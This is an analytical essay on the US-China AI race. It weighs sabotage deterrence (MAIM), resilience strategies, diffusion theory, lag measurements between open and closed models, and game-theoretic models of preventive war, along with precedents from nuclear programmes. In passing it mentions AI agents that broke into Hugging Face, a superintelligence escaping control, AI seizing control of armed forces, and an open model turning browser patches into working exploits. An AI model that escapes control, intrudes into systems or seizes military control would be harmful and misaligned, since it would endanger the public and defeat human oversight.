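A state might detect a dangerous project and know how to stop it, but hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation for sabotage while hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

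Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme, and the targeted state loses the project even if it never learns who was responsible. This explains why MAIM doesn't need the secure retaliatory forces that made nuclear deterrence work, but not why the saboteur would be willing to face the targeted state's response. Their example of the power grid makes this difficulty clearer, because if vague American threats have protected the grid, similar threats could protect American data centres from Chinese sabotage.

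Waiting to attack is also dangerous. The RAND critics argued that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to prevent the attack. A saboteur would therefore want to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

### Surviving a rival's lead

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Karl Mueller wrote the AGI Rideout strategy with David Frelinger. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack is to survive it before responding. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. They do not propose a way to win the race or slow it.

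Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that a conflict or attack did not halt its progress. It would also learn to counter quickly the new military capabilities that adversaries gain from AI. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and they hope to deter AI-fuelled conflict as well as survive it.

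Suppose a rival's AI finds a way to shut down electricity networks. A country with spare equipment and staff who can run the network by hand might restore power within hours, so the rival would gain much less from the attack and have less reason to make it. Resilience therefore reduces the value of winning. If it reduced that value from 100 to 30 in the earlier calculation, racing would offer no advantage over restraint, even without a threat of sabotage.

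Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a competitive reason for similar policies. A resilient country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later.

But countermeasures have to keep pace with the threats. If a year's lead in AI produced ten years of military progress, as in the OpenAI paper's example, the country behind might be preparing for weapons that its rival had already replaced. Better defences would also do little against a superintelligent system that had escaped everyone's control.

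### Restraint and reassurance

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for a sudden leap to superintelligence that probably won't happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and to be much stronger in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to validate its discoveries, and factories would have to make the resulting products. No country would suddenly gain control over the rest.

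He is more worried about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Great powers would cause few of these, so attacking Chinese data centres would not prevent them. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium and gives it four parts:

1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They also coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.
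2. **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and watches for misuse and loss of control.
3. **Investment.** It keeps developing and applying AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
4. **Resilience.** It disperses, conceals and hardens its AI infrastructure, improves cybersecurity, and prepares the public and essential services to cope with disruption.

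Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on being able to retaliate after an attack, not on constantly threatening to attack first. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

His proposals also work against each other. If the United States and China both conceal their AI infrastructure, each will find it harder to learn what the other is doing. Investment meant to avoid falling behind may look to the other side like an attempt to get ahead. Reassurance would have to be strong enough to offset both effects.

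### What each approach needs to be true

| | MAIM | AGI Rideout | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Fast enough to threaten domination but slow enough to detect and stop | Any pace at which countermeasures can keep up | Gradual and uneven |
| What a government must know | When a rival's project becomes intolerable | Which new capabilities it has to counter | How far rivals have got and where new dangers are appearing |
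| State of AI infrastructure | Open enough to sabotage | Resilient | Dispersed, concealed and hardened |
| What a rival must believe | Sabotage is likely and would work | A lead would not bring lasting dominance | Neither side is about to dominate or attack the other |

The approaches conflict most directly over data centres. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, while both alternatives try to protect AI from disruption. A government cannot fully follow both kinds of advice, and its choice may provoke its rival. If the United States hardened its data centres and China believed in MAIM, China could see this as preparation for a bid for superintelligence. But if the United States left its data centres exposed while China hardened its own, only the United States would be open to sabotage.

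Giving up sabotage also makes the value of winning the race more important. Without a threat of sabotage, q is zero, and a state does better by racing whenever success is worth more than restraint. Mazarr's argument therefore holds only if AI advances gradually enough that a lead brings a modest advantage, or if resilience is strong enough to keep the advantage modest. Frelinger and Mueller's argument depends less on how fast AI advances, but it also requires the defences to work.

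Resilience is useful under more assumptions, since better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help against criminals and accidents even if superintelligence never arrived. But MAIM is the only one of the three that tries to stop a reckless project before it can endanger everyone. Anyone who mainly fears loss of control would need to supplement either alternative with some other way of preventing it. Whatever one thinks of MAIM, Delaney recommends research on verification and AI safety, and closer government monitoring of AI research at home.

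Mazarr accepts that beliefs matter at least as much as reality. Leaders who expected a sudden leap might attack a rival's AI programme even if the leap was never going to happen. He sees little sign so far that either government thinks this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of serious strategic disadvantage.

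## The case that AI will spread rather than crown one winner

Many sceptics think no country can win AI the way advocates of racing imagine. They expect it to spread among countries and companies, as electricity and computers did, and to shift the balance of power over decades towards those who use it well. Most accept that AI will matter a great deal. They disagree with the advocates about how long a lead lasts and what the leader could do with it.

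### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, bases his case on past industrial revolutions. He rejects the "leading sectors" theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised. Under that theory, according to a review of Ding's book published by the IMF (2024), the first country to adopt a disruptive technology dominates the new industries and becomes the strongest economy.

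In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery spread gradually through its whole economy, though cotton textiles were the most striking new industry of Britain's industrial revolution. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, while the United States gained more from machine tools. It used them in many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with them. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry but did not overtake the United States, where businesses of all kinds made better use of computers.

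General-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers have uses almost everywhere, keep improving, and deliver their full benefits only after people reorganise their work around them. Ding (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, argues that the standard explanation of how countries come to lead in technology puts too much weight on institutions that help a country monopolise innovation. If AI is also a general-purpose technology, a country needs many people who can apply it more than it needs the best laboratory.

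In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding called the belief that China was about to overtake the United States an illusion and described China as "very much a fast follower". He also told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading new technology.

Some newer evidence favours China. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the congressional commission on China (USCC), describes how Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge little for using them. More people then use and improve the models, which attracts further users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. American companies use Chinese models too. The founder of Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, said in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) that switching most of the company's work to a Chinese model had cut its AI bill from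 $1 million a month to $100,000.

On Ding's theory, though, this saving helps the American economy no matter who built the model. Wide use abroad helps Chinese developers gain influence and improve their models, but it is not evidence that Chinese factories and hospitals are using AI well. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements.

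A more serious limit of Ding's theory is that it explains how economies overtook each other over decades, using technologies that could not help improve themselves. It does not rule out the kind of advantage Leopold Aschenbrenner fears, one that arrives within a year and that a government could use immediately.

### Is it an arms race?

Michael Horowitz, one of the editors of the RAND collection on AGI, argued in 2018 that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with a weapon. An armed force can use AI in logistics, intelligence, maintenance and missile guidance, and may use it well in one area and badly in another. Tanks illustrate Jim Mitre's point about adoption. Britain introduced them in 1916, but Germany used them to far greater effect in 1940.

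Horowitz expected military uses of AI to spread quickly where they grew out of commercial technology, because many countries could buy or copy that technology. He thought uses with no civilian equivalent would be harder to copy, because they might need secret data and rare skills. So by his argument, a country could hold a lasting lead in particular military systems.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, asked in 2021 whether the competition met the usual academic definition of an arms race. That definition, from the political scientist Michael Wallace, requires two or more rival states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Scholars have often treated growth of more than about 10 per cent a year, after inflation, as abnormal.

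Scharre concluded that AI did not meet the definition of an arms race. The Pentagon requested about $840 million for AI for the 2021 financial year, roughly 0.1 per cent of its budget. China's announced defence budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year, although outsiders doubt that it covers all military spending.

American spending has risen since. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes many drones and does not match the earlier one. That is only a little over 1 per cent of its total request. Spending on AI and autonomy alone might now meet the American half of the definition, but China publishes no comparable figure, so nobody can test the Chinese half. The enormous private investment in AI does not count, because companies are not buying weapons.

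The test is useful against careless claims, but it doesn't show that the competition is safe. Scharre himself worried that armed forces would deploy unreliable systems for fear of falling behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the same danger arises without any rise in military budgets.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended the comparison with electricity to superintelligence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects, though not trivial, will come through the same slow steps as those of earlier technologies. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt.

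Faster invention does not speed up the later steps by the same amount. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Hospitals, banks and armed forces have even more reason to move slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm.

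When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, fewer than one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Individuals had adopted chatbots much faster, but mostly for a small part of their working week. Business use has grown since. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero. The share of firms using AI is also a weak measure, because a company that tries a chatbot once counts the same as one that rebuilds its operations.

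Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is the wrong basis for policy. They argue that an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do as well as on how clever it is, and that governments can limit what it is allowed to do. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They would rather make society resilient, for example by giving defenders good tools and investigating accidents. Michael Mazarr, a strategist, gives similar advice.

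The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies less well to attacks. A hospital has to approve and install an AI system before it can benefit from it, but an attacker can use AI against the hospital without its permission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them first.

The spread of AI can also be dangerous in itself, because it could leave many more people able to do great harm. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI threatens national security mainly by putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, and by helping them to undermine societies from within.

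### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure a lead as the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest one. They compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which only their developers control. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are not the same.

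Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index and collects its dated findings in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a recent estimate for China.

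| Date | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open models behind closed ones | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Open models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
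| October 2026 | Open models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones | About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

The figures do not show a clear trend. By AISI's tests, the cyber gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch's later cyber figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap widened again. On AISI's short, separate problems, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it did about as well as a model released nearly seven months earlier. These networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tasks.

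The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on how it is measured. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Kimi scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released its closed model GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Kimi was nearly seven months behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so the lag could be long or almost zero.

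yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same difference with another index. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

Percentage gaps are even less informative, because they depend on where the scale starts. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but even GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored only 21 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro.

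Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. That correction could be too large, because private testers sometimes use outside hosting companies that run open models badly.

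Even with these doubts, the evidence supports part of each side's case. Followers have usually matched a new American capability within a year, and often within six or seven months. But the United States has stayed ahead overall, and Epoch AI reports that every model to set a new record on its index since 2023 was American. A country can therefore lead for years even though no single advantage lasts long. To turn that lead into lasting dominance, it would have to use a new capability decisively in the few months before others obtained it.

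Banks and hospitals can also use those months to repair their systems with the best closed models, before attackers get an open model that is equally good. Epoch AI reported in late October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### Why the gap stays small

Chinese developers do better than their computing power would predict. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, the American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which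 means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in one such campaign.

ChinaTalk compares following the leading AI developers to cycling close behind another rider, which saves effort. Chinese laboratories can also wait until others have shown that a training method works, or buy specialised training data after the price has fallen. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

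The estimate can also be used to work out roughly how much lead a company would lose by slowing down. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power equals a little over three months. By this estimate, an American company that gave half its computing power to safety research would lose about three months of its lead.

But policy can lengthen the American lead because rivals depend on American work. American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning from users. Anthropic reports early evidence that this has cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects them to find ways round this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that tighter limits on distillation and on renting chips abroad could widen the gap to nine months. AI spreads quickly partly because developers sell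 it to the public, so they could slow its spread by selling less of it.

Other supposed Chinese advantages do not seem to make up for the shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses most of it and that power stations cannot replace missing chips. She also cites research showing that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later.

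### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a far clearer lead in nuclear weapons after the Second World War than any country has in AI. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, had thought it might last up to twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

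Groves had tried to prolong the monopoly by controlling uranium. From 1944 American and British officials bought up ore around the world, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own. The Soviets found enough in Central Asia and also took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed on the design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviets one or two years. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen plans, since the Americans had already proved that it would work.

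The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave Washington less influence than it had hoped. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more accommodating. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb in Byrnes's pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe over the next three years, and in June 1948 it blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after Western aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year.

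Part of the explanation is that the United States had few usable weapons. In mid-1948 it had about 50 bombs, all unassembled, and a large team needed two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could deliver them. Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over access to Berlin was also hard to believe. The bomb may have helped deter a Soviet invasion, which nobody can prove, but it did not make Moscow give up what it already held.

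The United States stayed ahead after 1949. It tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design. But once both sides had weapons that could destroy cities, its lead did not let it dominate the Soviet Union.

Advocates of winning the race can fairly answer that an AI monopoly might be more useful than the American nuclear monopoly was. The American government needed years to build a few hundred bombs, whereas a company can copy a finished AI system as often as its computers allow. It might also be easier to threaten a cyberattack than to threaten the destruction of Moscow. But an AI lead of six or eight months would leave much less time to use it than the nuclear monopoly did.

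### What would make a lead last?

Secrecy could already be hiding a longer American lead than the public figures show. Epoch counts from the day a developer releases a model, so its figures leave out delays before release, like Anthropic's with Mythos. ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to the lead for this reason, though that number is a personal estimate. Longer delays would also give Chinese companies fewer new models to learn from. If learning from American models saves them six months, holding models back for six more months might leave the true gap about the same or even widen it. The American lead would still appear to the public to have shrunk.

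A self-sustaining loop in AI research would have a larger effect. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling their abilities also doubles the research they can do each month. The next doubling will be harder, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Progress speeds up if that doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last one, and slows down if it takes more.

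Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Research is twice as fast after each doubling, so the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third about 7, and the fifth less than 4. A rival that follows the same path a year later is one doubling behind when the leader completes its first and about two and a half behind when the leader completes its fifth, although the lag is still 12 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the rival is less than half a doubling behind when the leader completes its third.

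If AI systems were doing the research that improves them, a steady lag of six or seven months would not be reassuring, because the same lag would give the leader a growing advantage. The calculation leaves out copying, which would help the rival, and the computing power needed for experiments, which could slow both sides. If the leader's systems had to wait for more chips, doubling their abilities would not double their research output.

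Good measurements of this effect are scarce. In 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding agents have since improved so much that the result is a poor guide to their effect today, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their research.

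According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index have risen in a straight line since September 2024, which gives no sign of a loop that keeps getting faster. This is only weak evidence against such a loop, because equal gains on the index may not be equally useful in research, and the index leaves out anything developers have not yet released.

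## Would a state start a war to stop a rival's AI?

Even a temporary lead in AI could cause a war. A government might attack because it believes that a rival is about to pull ahead permanently and that this is its last chance to prevent it.

### Why a rising state's promises may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments fight. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. Two states with an even chance of winning a province, for example, could split it without a war. Fearon argued that they may still fail to agree. Each may know something about its own strength that the other does not, and have reasons to bluff. Or one may be unable to make a promise the other can believe, which he called a commitment problem.

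Shifts in power create commitment problems. Suppose one state is stronger today but expects its rival's AI to reverse their positions next year. The rival would promise not to use its future strength, because a war now would hurt it. But next year it will be able to demand more, and no court can enforce the promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it can still win, even if the rival is sincere.

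The basic worry is much older than Fearon's paper. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the logic. Two states dispute something worth 1 to each today and 1 tomorrow. The declining state would win a war today with probability q1 and one tomorrow with probability q2. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on. A war reduces the declining state's payoff by d and the rising state's by r.

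If the declining state fights today, it can expect 2q1 − d.

If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the two bargain again, and we can suppose that the declining state makes the offer. The rising state could expect (1 − q2) − r from fighting, so it will accept that much and no less. The declining state keeps the rest, q2 + r. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + q2 + r, and the declining state fights today if:

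2q1 − q2 > 1 + d + r

With q1 = 0.7 and q2 = 0.1, the left side is 1.3, so the declining state fights only if the two sides' costs of war total less than 0.3.

Even when fighting is rational, it is wasteful. Suppose each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War then leaves the declining state with 1.3 and the rising state with 0.5. Both would do better, with 1.35 and 0.65 respectively, if the rising state gave up the whole prize today and 0.35 of it tomorrow. But by tomorrow the declining state will be too weak to insist on more than 0.2. It can count on at most 1.2 from peace, so it fights.

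Governments would rarely be sure that such a shift was coming. Suppose q2 falls to 0.1 with probability p and otherwise stays at 0.7. If war costs nothing, it is worth 1.4 to the declining state, while peace is worth 1.7 − 0.6p, so the state fights only if it thinks the shift is more than 50 per cent likely. With total costs of 0.2, it would have to be more than 83 per cent sure, and with costs of 0.3 or more it would not fight at all.

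A rival's AI research is hard to follow, so a government could seldom be that sure, and Mazarr doubts that its intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seems sceptical that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share this scepticism would have little reason to attack American laboratories.

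But the threshold falls sharply if the winner will dominate for a very long time. If "tomorrow" counts ten times as much as today, the declining state fights when q1 + 10(q1 − q2) is greater than 1 plus the total costs. With the original probabilities, the left side is 6.7, so the state fights unless the total costs are at least 5.7 times what the prize is worth today. At zero cost, a 5 per cent chance of the shift is enough to make war worthwhile, down from 50 per cent. Talk of a permanent AI lead is therefore dangerous, because it can make a small suspicion seem worth fighting over.

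The example assumes that a war today would permanently stop the rival's AI. An attack that only delayed it by a year would be worth much less. The example also leaves out options short of war, such as sabotage.

### RAND's assessment

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who work on the politics of AGI at RAND, examined this problem without a formal model in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They worked through three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war, and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

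They later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which covers smaller attacks as well as war and reaches the same conclusion. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which their analysis rests:

1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how well different preventive measures would work
3. what those measures would cost
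4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The first three have counterparts in the worked example. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight eventually loses less by fighting now. According to the passage quoted by Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

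The worked example suggests why a state with the only AGI might be more likely to attack than a state that is behind. Suppose the state that is behind has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 5 per cent chance once its rival has AGI. The left side of the first inequality is then 2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.95. That is less than 1, so the state does not attack even if war has no costs. Now suppose a state with the only AGI has a 95 per cent chance of winning today, which will fall to 50 per cent when its rival catches up. The left side is then 2 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 1.4, so the state attacks if the total costs of war are below 0.4.

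The monopolist would also know that AGI works, while the state trying to prevent a monopoly has to guess, and it might use its AGI to make the attack cheaper or more effective. However, the difference nearly disappears if the future counts ten times as much as the present. The state that is behind then fights at total costs below 4, and the monopolist at costs below 4.45. Anyone who expects the winner to rule for generations therefore has reason to worry about an attack by either state.

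If Burdette and Demelash are right, the United States might launch a preventive attack, as well as China. The United States leads in AI, so it is the country most likely to have a monopoly to defend. American analysts have also discussed the case in which China comes close to AGI first and Washington considers military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system.

### Would leaders feel they had to strike?

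Views differ more sharply in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks a government might see an "imperative to strike first, even with incomplete information" if it believed a rival was close to AI that would neutralise its nuclear deterrent or give the rival an unstoppable cyber weapon. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months, whereas the Cold War superpowers had years to work out the idea of mutually assured destruction, set up contacts between their armed forces and agree on confidence-building measures.

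Fearon's chapter in the same volume answers the problem he described thirty years earlier. He accepts that AGI could bring a great deal of economic growth and better weapons, but he doubts that it would leave a nuclear-armed state unable to defend what it cares about most. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its superiority, has not been able to make it disarm.

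According to Fearon, conflict between nuclear powers resembles an auction more than a wrestling match. A stronger wrestler can throw a weaker one who cares more about the result, but nuclear powers bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. A state behind in AI could therefore resist demands that threatened its survival. In the worked example, q2 would fall much less than the state feared, at least on vital matters, and the costs of war would be enormous. If the total costs are 1 or more and both periods count equally, no shift in power can make fighting worthwhile, because the left side can't exceed 2.

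Fearon's reassurance depends on nuclear retaliation remaining possible, and whether it will is a separate dispute. The reassurance also does not cover everything that states fight over, because he expects early users of AI to be able to seize or defend some territory that the other side does not consider vital.

The contributors also disagree about whether uncertainty makes a strike more likely. Sarah Kreps fears the uncertain years before AGI because striking sooner can then seem safer than falling behind. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think that doubt about the size and duration of a lead gives governments less reason to take dramatic action. Both effects are possible, depending on how a government handles uncertainty. A government that weighs the odds will hesitate if it is unsure that a shift in power is coming, while one that plans for the worst case will act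 as if the shift were certain. Better information about the rival might calm a government that plans for the worst.

Karl Mueller's chapter adds that even a correct argument like Fearon's might not prevent an attack, because leaders act on what they believe. But he points out that Chinese leaders may not want to strike. They may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and use them better. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

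China's emphasis on adopting AI fits Mueller's suggestion better than Brundage's warning, but the warning would matter more if Chinese leaders became convinced that a lead would be permanent.

### Other ways AI could lead to war

In July 2025 Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mueller's chapter separates two conditions that help explain that conclusion. AI would first have to give leaders a new reason to use force, for example by making them feel insecure or invincible. Deterrence would then have to fail, since leaders with a reason to attack may still decide that the likely consequences are too severe. Much writing about AI and war deals only with the first condition.

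Better weapons could tempt a state to attack for gain rather than out of fear. Fearon gives the example of AI that helps China find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He takes this seriously but thinks the problem already exists without AGI. He guesses that, once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders in conventional war. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit.

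Leaders could also misjudge their chances. Rendall and colleagues warn that because AI makes the balance of power hard to measure, two states might go to war, each believing it was likely to win. One might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its computers. Fearon sees a possible benefit in the same uncertainty. A commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation and may be less willing to start one.

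AI might start a war without any leader deciding to. Mueller thinks it unlikely, at least in the near future, that AI could take control of armed forces on a large scale and begin a war, and that governments can prevent this. Brundage worries more about a different danger, a fast exchange between automated systems during a crisis.

Finally, a war that began for other reasons could come to include attacks on a rival's AI industry. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might make such attacks to weaken the other's economy or put pressure on its government. Iran did something similar on a small scale in March 2026, when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that data centres have become targets in war, but not that a state would start a war to destroy them.

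Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how heavy the losses would be. He is more concerned about small or hidden attacks that seem likely to bring few losses but then escalate. He also admits that major wars often begin when clever leaders with fairly good information make bad decisions, and he does not expect AI to fix this.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

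Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that a government might attack a rival to stop. The main attacks were these:

| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–44 | Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers | Heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway | Germany lost most of its supply, but it was not close to a bomb |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Slight damage |
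| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor | Israel destroyed it, and Iraq began a larger secret programme |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Unfinished reactors at Bushehr, Iran | Heavy damage, but Iran later finished one with Russian help |
| 1991 | United States and its allies | Nuclear sites in Iraq | Partial damage; inspectors later found and dismantled much more |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria | Israel destroyed it, and Syria did not retaliate |
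| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Nuclear sites in Iran | Severe damage; Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

None of the states that owned these programmes had nuclear weapons. In four of the seven cases, the attacker was already at war with the country whose programme it hit, so it did not have to decide whether the strike was worth starting a war. The clearest success was in Syria, where the target was a single reactor that the country could not easily replace. The attack on Osirak had a worse result for Israel, because Iraq responded by enriching uranium in secret and putting far more people and money into the effort. The 2025 strikes on Iran did not end its conflict with the United States, and the two were fighting again by March 2026.

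Governments also considered several attacks that they did not carry out. During the American nuclear monopoly and for some years afterwards, some American officers and officials favoured war against the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the Eisenhower administration ruled it out in 1954. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but the Soviet leaders were not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an American attack the next year, a month before China's first test. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's main nuclear site but made an agreement instead.

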